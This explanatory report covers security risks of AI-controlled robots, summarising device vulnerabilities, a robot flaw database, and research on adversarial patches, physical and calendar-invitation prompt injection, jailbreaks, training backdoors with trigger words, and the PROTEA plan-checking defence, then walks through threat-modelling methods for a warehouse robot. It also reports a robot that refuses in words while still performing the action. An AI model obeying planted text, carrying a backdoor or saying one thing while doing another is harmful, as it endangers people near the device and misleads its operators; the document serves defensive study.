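The Vision 60, made by Ghost Robotics, is a rugged four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute dated 27 July, describes three serious flaws in version 5.5.0 of the app that controls it:

- Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its control page without logging in, watch its cameras, steer it, and start or stop it.
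- Someone with a modified copy of the app could join an operator's session unnoticed and take partial control.
- An attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

The third flaw is the most worrying for people near the robot, because an operator who relied on that connection to stop it would have been unable to. The first flaw also let strangers trigger the emergency stop. Stopping a robot is usually safe, but not if it is carrying something down a staircase or blocking an exit.

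All three attacks require access to the robot's own Wi-Fi or local network, so they are much harder to carry out at a distance than the attacks on Shark and Yarbo. INCIBE lists no known use of the flaws by attackers and does not say how many robots the researchers tested. It also reported no fix, and Modern Robotics & A.I. found none in December. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) had described three other flaws in the robot nine months earlier, one of them critical.

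The severity scores for these flaws are of limited help in judging the danger to people. INCIBE rates the three flaws between 7.7 and 8.7 out of 10, and VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* gives the G1's Bluetooth flaw 7.7. The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), whose basic version measures how easy an attack is and how far it compromises the secrecy, correctness and availability of a computer system. CVSS has optional entries for human safety, but neither organisation used them here. An office printer and a 90-pound humanoid could therefore receive the same score for the same type of flaw, and a company that repairs its highest-scoring flaws first could leave a dangerous robot until last.

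### Counting known flaws

Individual demonstrations can't show whether these robots are typical. On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The security company VicOne helped build it. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first results, which use data up to 16 November.

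| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attackable over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robot flaws attackable over a network with no login or action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaws with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaws judged able to have serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

Only 8 of the 1,134 records described flaws that required someone to touch the hardware. This supports the impression from the G1, Shark and Vision 60 that locking a robot in a storeroom will not do much by itself to protect it. However, the records include flaws in drones and AI software, so the 79.1% figure isn't for robots alone.

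Confirmed fixes were less common for flaws in robots than for flaws in AI software, where 90% had one. But a flaw without a confirmed fix isn't necessarily still open. The company may have repaired it without telling anyone, as software companies sometimes do, and robot makers may be worse at publishing fixes. Either way, an owner who can't find out whether a robot is safe to use has a problem.

The safety figure needs the most caution. The Robotic Hacking Community stresses that the 31.8% reflects its own analysis, not proven attacks. The published totals also don't show how many of the 81 safety-related flaws are among the 167 that an attacker could use over a network without a login. All 81 could be among them, or none could, since 81 and 167 add up to 248, less than the total of 255 flaws. The figures therefore don't show that a third of robot flaws would let a stranger on the internet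 hurt someone.

The shares also don't describe robots in use. Each record counts once, whether the flaw affects a single laboratory prototype or a million vacuum cleaners. Researchers tend to examine products that they can afford and take apart, and a company that invites outside testing may collect more records than one that threatens researchers with legal action. The database is good evidence that remotely usable flaws are common among published robot flaws, but a warehouse operator can't use it to estimate how likely an attack is.

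### Why so few injuries?

Attackers have injured few people, which is surprising if robots are this easy to take over. A sceptic might conclude that the danger is mostly theoretical and that companies would do more good by spending their cybersecurity budgets on guards and training.

Part of the answer is that the danger has been small so far. Most connected robots in people's homes are vacuum cleaners, which can't do much harm, and powerful robots that work close to people are still fairly rare. Criminals usually want money, and they can get it by stealing data or locking a company's computers without hurting anyone. Researchers found the flaws described above and reported them to the manufacturers, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the Shark flaw before the company fixed it. Modern Robotics & A.I. reasonably tells British households that the practical risk to them is small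 today.

These reasons may not last. Companies are putting stronger robots into workplaces, and AI systems are making it easier to find flaws. A criminal who can stop a hundred warehouse robots could demand a ransom, and might injure a worker without meaning to. States and their supporters have already attacked heating and power systems in winter.

The count may also be too low. An attack on a machine can look like a breakdown, especially if investigators aren't looking for an intruder. Iranian engineers saw centrifuges fail while their screens showed normal readings. At the Saudi plant, the safety system had already caused a shutdown in June 2017, two months before the one that exposed Triton, and the first investigators didn't identify an attack. If a robot arm hit a worker, investigators would probably check the sensors, the brakes and the worker's training first. Without reliable records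 of the robot's commands and where they came from, they might never find out that an attacker had sent them.

Even a complete count would prove less than it appears to. Suppose that a group of robots has worked for a total of *n* robot-years (100 robots for two years make 200 robot-years) and that no attack has injured anyone. If such injuries happen independently and at a constant yearly rate *r* per robot, the chance of seeing none is *e*^(−*rn*). This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, so the record rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above roughly:

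*r* = 3 / *n*

In the invented warehouse example, random failures caused 0.0001 accidents per robot per year. To show that attacks cause fewer than that, the logistics company would need about 30,000 robot-years without an injury from an attack. A fleet of 1,000 robots, the most that GXO and Apptronik plan to introduce, would take 30 years to reach that total. After one year without such an injury, the company could rule out only rates above 0.003, which is 30 times the rate from random failures.

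The calculation also understates the company's risk, because attacks are neither independent nor constant. A thousand robots that use the same fleet service are more like one large target than a thousand separate tests. They can all work safely for years and then all become dangerous on the day someone finds a flaw in the service. The attack rate can also change overnight when someone publishes a method, and the robots' earlier record can't be used to predict that.

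A low injury count shows that attacks on devices aren't a major cause of injury today and that most known flaws haven't led to physical harm. This is a good reason not to treat every flaw in a vacuum cleaner as an emergency. But the count is much too weak to justify leaving attackers out of the safety case for a machine that can crush a hand, particularly when researchers have already taken control of similar machines.

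## How can the AI itself be turned against people near the device?

Someone can make an AI-controlled robot dangerous without breaking into it. The attacks on Unitree, Shark and Yarbo robots relied on flaws in passwords, wireless links or cloud services. But a robot that runs on a learned model also acts on images, sounds and text, some of which a stranger can often change. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker who can manipulate information the model relies on may not need to reach the motor controller.

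An attacker can alter objects or signals so that the model misjudges the scene, leave instructions where the model will read them, or word a request so that the model ignores its restrictions. An attacker with earlier access can tamper with the model's training data.

The effect depends partly on the robot's design. Some robots use a planner, usually a large language model, that turns a request into a list of steps for other software to carry out. *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026) gives the example of a request to cut up an apple, which becomes steps such as finding the apple, putting it on the board and picking up the knife. A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns a request directly into movements, so there may be no readable list of steps for another program to check before the robot moves.

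### Objects that mislead the robot's vision

Image-recognition models react to patterns that people barely notice. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues altered a stop sign so that a model classified it as a speed limit sign. The attack used a meaningless pattern that pushed the model's calculations towards the wrong answer. *Extended to Reality* (2026) cites the attack as typical of early work in this field.

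With a VLA model, the same trick can affect movement directly. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this and several other attacks in simulation on three openly available VLA models, using four sets of ten tasks such as picking up objects and moving them. They then tried three of the attacks on a real seven-joint robot arm controlled by π0-fast, a variant of the π0 model.

One attack used a printed patch within the camera's view. In simulation, the model OpenVLA failed every task when the patch was present, while SpatialVLA failed 55% of tasks and π0-fast failed 25%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model encodes movements, with OpenVLA using the simplest scheme. A patch that defeats one robot may therefore have little effect on another, so an attacker would benefit from knowing which model the target runs.

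With the patch, the real arm failed 42.5% of its tasks, and in one case it lost control and crashed into a rubbish bin. But this figure includes any tasks the arm would have failed anyway. In another part of the study, altered versions of the same model failed 40% of their ordinary tasks on the same arm with no attack under way. If the unaltered model was about as unreliable, the patch did little to raise the failure rate.

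Other images made the models stop responding. In simulation, this worked in 60% of trials on π0-fast and 95% on OpenVLA. A frozen arm is usually less dangerous than one moving at random, but not if it is supporting a patient's weight.

### Text that the robot treats as an order

Prompt injection means hiding hostile instructions in material that a model reads or sees, which for a robot can be a printed sign. Liu and colleagues stress that the robot reads the sign correctly. The mistake comes afterwards, when the model treats a stranger's words as an instruction from its user, so a sharper camera would make the attack more reliable.

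In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested misleading signs on AI systems that land drones in an emergency, drive cars and track objects from the air, and on a real robotic vehicle. They used generative AI to find the wording most likely to work, according to UC Santa Cruz's *misleading text can hijack ai enabled robots* (2026). Their signs consistently did better than earlier attacks.

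Text in an image can also get past a model's safety training. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) cites tests in which such text raised the success rate of attacks on safety-trained models from 5% to 77%. Those tests measured the models' answers, not robot movements.

Simulations can make such attacks look more effective than they would be in a real building. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), researchers fed the hostile text straight into the list of things the robot had observed. They treat their success rates as an upper limit, because a real camera would sometimes misread the sign. The robot may also fail to carry out a corrupted plan. In *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026), false written descriptions of the scene changed a planner's plans in three simulated environments, but a changed plan did not always change the final result,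 so studies that count only corrupted plans overstate the physical danger. A small test on a real robot showed that the attack could alter its movements.

Printed text can switch a real robot from one learned movement to another. At a 2026 security conference in Taiwan, VicOne, the company that helped build the database of robot flaws, showed a robot dog that it had trained to adopt a fighting pose at a picture of a boxer and make a heart shape at a picture of a smiling woman. When a researcher placed a flyer with large, bold text about combat in front of the woman's picture, the dog raised its front legs to punch, according to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*. This is weak evidence about robots in general, because VicOne sells robot security and had already taught the dog to punch, and a single performance can't show how often the trick works.

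A robot that ignored all text would be safe from malicious signs, but it would also ignore a notice that the floor ahead is wet. If it heeds warnings, attackers can use false but plausible ones to keep it stopped or distracted, as *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes. The VLA model in the warehouse would need some way to distinguish the site manager's notice from one that a visitor taped to a shelf, and the wording alone may not be enough.

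### From a calendar invitation to an open window

Text can manipulate the AI without being near the device. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that text in a calendar invitation could make Google's Gemini assistant open a window, switch on a boiler or turn on the lights in someone's home.

The attack started with hostile text in the title of an invitation. When the user asked Gemini about upcoming events, a calendar program fetched the title and passed it to the central language model, which plans what the assistant does next. Google had tried to limit this kind of risk by preventing one program within the assistant from starting another. The hostile text got around this barrier by delaying the action until the user's next message, such as a thank-you. The central model then called the home-control program itself, as it was allowed to do, and that program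 operated the window.

The attacker needed only the victim's email address and calendar settings that let the invitation in, not a stolen password or a flaw in the window's motor. The attack worked because the attacker's text entered the same conversation as the user's requests, and the assistant acted on both with the user's permissions.

Nassi and colleagues ran these attacks on their own accounts, using a real product and real devices, and recorded them on video. They did not measure how often the attacks succeeded. They rated the risk from the window attack as critical, partly because a burglar could climb in, and the risk from the boiler and lights attacks as high. They also rated the attacks as "very likely", but that score reflects how little equipment, skill and time an attacker needs, not how many people will try.

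Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google responded with several defences, including better detection of hostile text and more requests for confirmation before sensitive actions. The researchers estimated that a full set of defences would reduce the risk from the window attack to medium. Asking for confirmation is practical for a window that opens once a day, but it would be much harder to use on a robot whose model produces new movements twice a second.

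### Why text filters miss dangerous commands

A user can also try to word prompts so that a model ignores its restrictions, which researchers call jailbreaking. The best-known early work on robots is RoboPAIR, a 2024 program that automatically searches for prompts that work. The University of Pennsylvania's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* reports a 100% success rate against a Unitree Go2 robot dog, a wheeled robot and a driving simulator. These systems used models that are now several generations old, so the figure doesn't show how vulnerable current robots are.

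Developers can filter out harmful requests before they reach a robot or train its model to refuse them, but both defences work less well on robots than on chatbots. One reason is that a robot can refuse a request in words and still carry it out. BadRobot, an earlier study cited by Liu and colleagues, drew attention to this mismatch. A test that checks only the robot's reply could record a successful refusal while the arm does what the attacker wanted.

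A more basic problem is that many dangerous commands contain no harmful language. Suppose someone tells the warehouse robot to put a carton on the top shelf. That is safe if the carton is light and the aisle is empty, but it could seriously injure someone if the carton weighs 20 kilograms and a worker is kneeling below. A filter that reads only the words has to treat both cases the same way, so it either allows the dangerous one or stops the robot from doing its job. Better training can't solve this, because the text doesn't include the carton's weight or the worker's position.

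Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, explain that a sensible command can be physically unsafe because language leaves out force, friction, timing and exact position, which determine whether a movement hurts someone. They report that robots have applied too much force or chosen an unstable grip after misinterpreting instructions such as "move quickly". The same movement can be harmless or dangerous depending on small differences in the robot's pose or the material it is holding.

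An attacker can cause harm by giving a robot an ordinary instruction at a bad moment. *AuthGuard-R* cites research on an attack called Blindfold, which uses innocent language to hide an unsafe physical effect. Spreading the harm over several steps makes it even harder to spot. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later uses it to serve coffee. Each step can look harmless on its own, so detecting the danger requires keeping track of what is in the cup.

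### Behaviour planted during training

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until a chosen trigger, such as a word or an object, sets it off. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes backdoors that researchers at Binghamton University in New York planted in robot planners.

Robot companies often adapt a large language model to a particular job by training a small add-on, a set of numbers that steers the model towards plans suited to a kitchen, for instance. The attacker supplies poisoned data for this training or carries it out for the company, but doesn't touch the large language model itself, which usually runs on a central server. In *AI Robots Fall Prey to Trigger Words*, gHale (2026) quotes Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers who studied this attack, who argues that it is realistic because many robotics companies rely on outsiders to train their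 models.

The Binghamton team tested seven open models on household tasks, with two trigger words each. The researchers poisoned about a tenth of the training data. When a trigger word appeared in a request, the planner produced the full set of harmful steps between 97.3% and 100% of the time. Without a trigger, it behaved safely at least 99.4% of the time.

These figures are for written plans. The team also ran plans in a household simulator, but only to check that the backdoor did not interfere with ordinary work. Across six tasks, the planners with backdoors succeeded slightly more often on average than the clean ones, so a deployer who tried out such a robot on everyday jobs would have no reason to suspect it. In a physical test, a real robot arm followed a harmful plan and "cut" a toy hand with a toy knife. This demonstration shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but it did not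 measure how often the attack would work on real hardware.

The researchers also planted up to 20 triggers at once, so that an attacker could switch between them. Even the least effective of the 20 worked 98.1% of the time. But unrelated words also set off the harmful behaviour 1.6% of the time, so a developer could look for the backdoor by adding random words to ordinary requests. If each word has an independent 1.6% chance of setting it off, testing 200 different words would expose the backdoor with a probability of about 96% (1 − 0.984²⁰⁰). This check would take little effort, though an attacker who knew about it could try to lower the rate.

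Backdoors can work on VLA models too. Li and colleagues poisoned 4% of the training data so that the robot carried out a whole sequence of movements chosen by the attacker when a certain object was in view and the instruction contained a certain phrase. In simulation, this succeeded in 58.4% of trials on average across the three models. They also tested an earlier backdoor that makes the robot open its gripper. The table compares results for π0-fast, the model they tested on the real arm over 200 trials.

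| Attack on π0-fast | What counts as success | Simulation | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed patch | The robot fails its task | 24.8% | 42.5% |
| Gripper backdoor | The robot stops working and lets go | 94.0% | 20.0% |
| Sequence backdoor | The robot performs the attacker's chosen movements | 48.2% | 50.0% |

The gripper backdoor worked far less often on the real arm than in simulation, while the sequence backdoor worked about equally well in both. The tasks were different, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable, but the results are a reason not to assume that success or failure in simulation will carry over to a real device. The sequence backdoor is more worrying because random failures rarely produce a complete, purposeful action. The actions chosen for the experiment were harmless, such as putting a piece of fried chicken on a plate instead of in the bin.

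A trigger still has to reach the robot, which limits who can use a backdoor. In a home, the attacker might have to speak to the robot or get someone else to say the word. It could be easier in the warehouse, where the order software writes the instructions. If these include product names, a supplier could put a trigger word in one. A trigger object could arrive in an ordinary delivery.

The defences Li and colleagues tried did not work well. Adding random noise to the images or making small changes to the text had almost no effect on the sequence backdoor in OpenVLA. Asking another language model to spot suspicious instructions cut the backdoor's success rate from 75% to 55%. Adding a protective message to every instruction stopped the backdoor completely but also stopped the robot from completing any normal task.

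### Checking the plan before the robot moves

The Binghamton group also developed a defence, PROTEA, which uses a second language model as a judge. Before the robot acts, PROTEA removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room and gives the judge one step of the plan at a time. After each safe step, another call to the language model updates the description to record, for example, that the cup now contains bleach. If the judge classifies a step as harmful, the robot stops.

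To test it, Altaweel and colleagues took 750 ordinary household plans from a simulator and wrote 91 harmful behaviours to insert into them. Some were obvious, such as putting paper on a stove and turning the stove on. Others spread the harm over as many as 13 actions, and in the hardest cases at least five harmless actions separated the harmful ones. Six language models each served as the judge.

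The researchers also tried a simpler method, in which the judge read the whole plan and the full description of the room at once. Recall, the share of harmful plans that the judge caught, ranged from 51% with Microsoft's Phi-4 to 96% with xAI's Grok-3-mini. Precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was more than 90% with every judge.

PROTEA's step-by-step method helped the three weaker judges find more of the harmful plans, especially the hard ones. It made the three stronger judges worse:

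| Judge | Recall, whole plan | Recall, PROTEA | Precision, whole plan | Precision, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

These judges raised too many false alarms when they checked one action at a time. They flagged a robot for walking towards a bin and for throwing away clean towels, which is wasteful but not dangerous. gHale quotes Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, calling the defence "reasonably accurate". That is fair for the best combinations of judge and method, but a developer can't assume the more elaborate check is better. All six judges are weak by the standards of late 2026, so newer models may do better with either method.

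False alarms would be a bigger problem in use than in the experiment, because attacks would be much rarer. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is malicious, and a judge catches 95% of malicious plans and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. In 10,000 plans, it would raise about 200 false alarms and at most one real alarm. Staff who saw that many false alarms would soon start to ignore all alarms.

PROTEA also needs an untampered judge, an accurate description of the room and a readable plan, and an attacker may be able to undermine any of these. If false text has corrupted the description, the judge will reason from the same false facts as the planner. The step that predicts the result of each action can also introduce errors. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns of a "predictive safety illusion", in which a confident but wrong prediction makes a dangerous action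 look safe. Many VLA models never produce a list of steps, so PROTEA in its present form would have no plan to check.

### Is the language model to blame?

Researchers disagree about where these failures come from. Some treat them as language-model problems, since prompt injection, jailbreaking and backdoors also affect chatbots. They see the robot as a chatbot whose mistakes have worse consequences, and their solution is a model that is harder to manipulate. Others see an AI-controlled robot as a cyber-physical system, a machine in which software and physical processes control each other. Engineers have studied false sensor readings and tampered commands in such systems for decades.

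Ma and colleagues argue that neither view is enough, and attribute many failures to mismatches between the parts of the system. A planner can produce a reasonable plan and a controller can follow it accurately, yet the device may still hurt someone because neither part checked what the plan would do in that particular room. Small errors can also build up over a task without any single part clearly failing.

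One way to test these views is to imagine that one part of the system is perfect. A model that never confused a stranger's text with its user's orders would stop both the calendar invitation and the flyer, but perfect network security would not, because the hostile text arrived through channels that were meant to be open. These attacks mostly support the first view, although the calendar attack also exploited an ordinary permissions weakness that let the assistant open a window without asking. Backdoors are also mainly a problem with the model and its suppliers.

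The carton on the top shelf is different because a model that always obeyed its real user and no one else would still carry out the order, and so would a controller with no flaws. The same is true if someone with a stolen staff account gives the order deliberately. Ma and colleagues' argument is strongest in these cases. It is less convincing as a general account of security because several of their examples are accidents, such as cars that failed to recognise pedestrians, and known weaknesses in models explain most of the attacks that researchers have demonstrated so far.

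Other surveys classify attacks rather than look for a single cause. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, reviewed more than 500 papers and sorted attacks by the ability they target, from perception to planning and action. They point out that Ma and colleagues did not classify attacks and defences in detail for each component. Liu and colleagues sort attacks by the first part of the system that an attacker corrupts, which is more useful to a developer deciding where to put a defence. The 58 attacks they collected concentrate on perception and on the link between the model's decisions and the robot's actions, while the 61 defences concentrate on checking actions just before or while the robot carries them out. Researchers have paid much less attention to the robot's long-term memory, its internal messaging and its communication with other robots. Liu and colleagues caution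 that these counts show what researchers chose to study, not which attacks are most likely.

The dispute affects which defences developers pay for. A developer who blames the language model will invest in training and filters, which can't catch a harmless-sounding order given at a dangerous moment. A developer who relies only on traditional machine safety will miss dangers that the safety sensors can't detect. The warehouse robot's laser scanner would stop it from driving into a worker regardless of what was written on a sign, but a scanner near the floor can't detect that a carton on the top shelf is about to fall, or that a cup contains bleach.

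## How is a threat model for such a device built?

A threat model sets out what an institution must protect, who might attack it, how they could do it and what the consequences would be. For a device that can injure people, it has to cover misleading signs and poisoned training data as well as weak passwords and open wireless links, because an attacker will use whichever is easiest.

Building one takes eight steps:

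1. Draw the control chain and mark its trust boundaries.
2. List the injuries to prevent.
3. Find the commands or data that could cause each injury.
4. Name the plausible attackers.
5. Trace the routes they could take.
6. Rate the impact and feasibility of each threat.
7. Decide how to treat each threat.
8. Set the events that will reopen the analysis.

No published method handles all eight well, so analysts combine several. STPA-Sec helps most with injuries and commands, while STRIDE and MITRE ATLAS help most with routes. ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for road vehicles, helps most with ratings and later reviews. The warehouse robot example, again with invented figures, shows how the methods fit together.

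### Drawing the control chain

The analyst draws every part of the robot's control chain, from the cameras and the order software to the motors, and adds an arrow for each flow of data or commands. The analyst includes rare flows too. For example, a technician's laptop may connect to the safety controller only twice a year, but it can change the settings that protect people.

A trust boundary is a point where information gains influence over what the system does. Liu and colleagues place one wherever information passes into a part of the system with more authority to decide or act. For example, the text on a carton label crosses a trust boundary when the VLA model starts using it to choose movements.

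An analyst can find the boundaries by using the four layers that Feng and colleagues describe. Sensors and motors form the lowest layer, followed by the operating system and middleware, then the AI and control software, and finally the cloud services. Drivers and internal wiring connect the first and second layers, middleware messages connect the second and third, and internet links and updates connect the robot to the cloud. An office network diagram usually shows only the internet links.

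A VLA model may not produce a readable plan, so the diagram often shows it as a single box with images and words as inputs and movements as outputs. The analyst then has to concentrate on those inputs and outputs.

A single institution rarely knows enough to complete the drawing. The robot's maker knows which commands the maintenance connection accepts, but only the logistics company knows how close its staff work to the shelves. ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), the final draft of ISO/SAE 21434, provides for a written agreement between customer and supplier on who does which part of the security work. The warehouse robot needs the same kind of agreement, and it should include the integrator, who chose the safety controller's initial settings.

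### Working back from the injury

STPA-Sec begins with the losses to prevent, whereas security analysts often begin with a list of valuable data or known attacks. William Young and Nancy Leveson presented STPA-Sec in 2013 as a security version of STPA, a hazard analysis method that Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

STPA treats a system as a set of controllers that issue commands. For each command, the analyst considers four ways it could lead to harm. For the warehouse robot's stop command, these are:

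- **The stop never comes.** The robot drives into a worker.
- **The stop comes when it shouldn't.** The arm freezes with a heavy carton overhead, or the robot blocks a fire exit.
- **The stop comes too late.** The robot brakes but still reaches the worker.
- **The stop ends too soon.** The arm moves again while a worker is freeing a trapped hand.

After that, the analyst looks for ways a hostile actor could cause each case. This order makes it easier to notice legitimate commands that are dangerous in a particular situation, such as the instruction to put a carton on the top shelf.

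STPA-Sec has no scale for rating the difficulty of an attack and no catalogue of attack techniques. Two teams with different experience could therefore identify the same dangerous command but very different ways an attacker could cause it.

### How one stored number can defeat a safety zone

Tracing the late stop leads to a setting that few people would think of as a security matter. Suppose the scanner's inner zone reaches 2 metres from the robot, and the safety controller limits the robot to 1.5 metres per second (m/s) when someone is in the outer zone. Once the scanner detects a worker at the edge of the inner zone, the robot travels at its original speed *v* for a reaction time *t*, then brakes with a steady deceleration *a*. Its stopping distance is:

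*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*)

With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a deceleration of 1.5 m/s², the robot needs 0.30 + 0.75 = 1.05 metres to stop from 1.5 m/s, which leaves almost a metre to spare.

If an intruder raises the speed limit to 3 m/s, the robot can need 0.60 + 3.00 = 3.60 metres to stop. It would reach a worker standing 2 metres away while still moving at about 2.2 m/s, roughly a slow jog. Doubling the speed more than triples the stopping distance because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

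This can happen without any component failing. The scanner detects the worker, the controller orders a stop and the brakes work normally, so an engineer who tested each part separately would find nothing wrong.

The same formula shows how far each value can change before the robot no longer stops within 2 metres, if the others stay the same:

| Value | Normal | Robot no longer stops in time |
|---|---|---|
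| Speed limit near people | 1.5 m/s | above about 2.17 m/s |
| Depth of inner zone | 2 m | below 1.05 m |
| Reaction time | 0.2 s | above about 0.83 s |
| Deceleration | 1.5 m/s² | below about 0.66 m/s² |

These limits are generous because the formula assumes that the worker stands still and the scanner measures perfectly. A real zone needs extra depth for people walking towards the robot and for measurement errors.

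The safety controller stores the speed limit and the zone depth, so someone with access to its settings can change either directly. The reaction time and deceleration depend more on hardware, but software may affect them too. For example, an attacker might slow the controller's response by flooding it with messages, or weaken the braking if the robot stores its braking force as a setting.

ISO/SAE define an asset as an object that has value or contributes to value, and note that compromising an asset can lead to damage. The robot's speed limit meets this definition even though it isn't secret. The logistics company could publish it without making anyone less safe, but only people with authority should be able to change it. An asset list that contained only customer records, passwords and model weights would omit it.

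### Attackers and their routes

Describing attackers by what they can access is more useful than describing them by their motives. Liu and colleagues distinguish attackers who can only give the robot words or objects and watch the result from those who know something about its design. Others have the model's weights or training data, or access to the robot's network and passwords. Being physically near the robot is a separate advantage.

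In the warehouse, plausible attackers include a visitor with a printed sheet, a former technician whose password still works, and an employee of the company that trained the model. A criminal gang might break in through the fleet service and demand a ransom. The logistics company can find out what each attacker could reach.

STRIDE helps the analyst follow their routes across the drawing. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced it at Microsoft in 1999 as a list of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Spoofing means pretending to be someone else, repudiation means denying an action that nobody can prove, and elevation of privilege means gaining powers one shouldn't have.

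The analyst considers all six STRIDE threat types for each arrow in the data-flow diagram. On the maintenance connection, an intruder might pose as a technician, alter the speed limit, or make a change that leaves no record. Using STRIDE would also have prompted questions about the cloud flaws at Unitree and Shark, which let someone use a valid account or vacuum to reach other people's devices.

STRIDE was designed for software, and its categories don't separate threats by their physical consequences. Changing a robot's display name and changing its speed limit both count as tampering. STRIDE also has no obvious category for an order that an authorized person sends through the proper channel but that is dangerous at that moment.

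The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, based on real incidents and researchers' demonstrations. It covers poisoned training data, prompt injection and inputs designed to fool a model, which someone who knows mainly about networks might forget when building a threat model. But the catalogue can't show what a technique would make a particular robot arm do, and it can't include techniques that nobody has made public.

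Once the analyst has found a route, Liu and colleagues suggest recording the first boundary the attacker crosses, the technique, the path through the system and the final effect. This record helps identify who should act. If a supplier's employee plants a backdoor, for example, the first boundary crossed is in the supplier's training process, even though the trigger may reach the warehouse months later. The logistics company could spend heavily on its own network without closing that route.

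### Rating and treating the threats

ISO/SAE 21434 applies only to mass-produced road vehicles, and it defines damage as harm to road users. A warehouse robot can't formally comply with the standard, but the robot's maker can use its method.

The method combines a threat's impact with its feasibility, meaning how easy the attack would be. Feasibility doesn't include the chance that someone will decide to attack. This avoids Ladkin's objection that engineers can't measure an attacker's motives, although analysts must still estimate the effort an attack would take.

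Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025), in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, describe how the standard covers four kinds of impact: safety, financial, privacy and operational. It allows analysts to concentrate on the most critical, which for a robot working near people is safety. One recommended way to rate feasibility is to give an attack points for five kinds of difficulty:

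| Factor | Points, from easiest to hardest |
|---|---|
| Time | one week 0, one month 1, six months 4, three years 10, ten years 19 |
| Expertise | layperson 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the device | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, custom-built 7, several custom-built items 9 |

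Feasibility is high for a total of 13 or less, medium for 14 to 19, low for 20 to 24, and very low for 25 or more. The points for time probably come from an earlier draft, because Röttgermann and colleagues cite a table in an annex that the final draft doesn't have. An analyst should check them against the published standard.

The next table applies the method to five threats against the warehouse robot. The feasibility scores are for human attackers working without AI.

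| Threat | Possible injury | First boundary crossed | Impact | Feasibility | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder raises the speed limit | Robot hits a worker | Fleet service | Severe | Low (20) | Reduce before use |
| Intruder sends out a false model update | Arm drops a heavy carton on a worker | Update system | Severe | Medium (17) | Reduce before use |
| Visitor puts up a misleading sign | Robot stacks a carton badly and it falls | Text the model reads | Major | High (11) | Reduce, or keep people away from high shelves |
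| Supplier's employee plants a backdoor | Robot makes a dangerous movement on a trigger | Model training | Severe | Very low (29) | Test on delivery, then retain |
| Outsider jams the Wi-Fi | Robot stops and blocks an exit | Wireless link | Moderate | High (8) | Reduce |

The 20 points for the speed limit are made up of 4 for six months' work, 8 for several experts, 3 for restricted knowledge, 1 for an easy window of opportunity and 4 for specialised equipment. The attackers might, for example, need experts in both cloud services and industrial controllers, and a similar controller to practise on.

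An institution can avoid a risk, reduce it, share it or retain it. Retaining a risk means accepting it with a reason. If cybersecurity is part of the physical safety duty, a low rating isn't enough reason to retain a risk while a further precaution is reasonably practicable. The table therefore includes a test for backdoors, such as the inexpensive check with random words, even though backdoor attacks are rated very low for feasibility.

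ISO/SAE define a damage scenario in terms of harm to "a road user", so the basic rating may be the same whether an attack reaches one device or a thousand. But a false update could reach every robot in the fleet on the same morning, while a sign affects only the robots that pass it. An analyst should therefore separately record how many devices each attack could reach.

The scores also look more exact than they are. Röttgermann and colleagues expect different experts to choose different values, and warn that a points system can't remove this uncertainty. If an analyst thought a single expert could raise the speed limit, the total would fall from 20 to 18 and the rating would change from low to medium.

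### What AI does to the difficulty of an attack

Three of the five factors (time, expertise and knowledge of the device) depend largely on what an attacker has to know or work out, and AI can supply much of this. AI's help matters especially for the time score, which includes the time spent finding the flaw as well as carrying out the attack, according to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023).

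*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported that engineers with no formal security training asked the AI company Anthropic's new model to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working attack the next morning. In another test, the model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, while its predecessor did so only twice in several hundred attempts.

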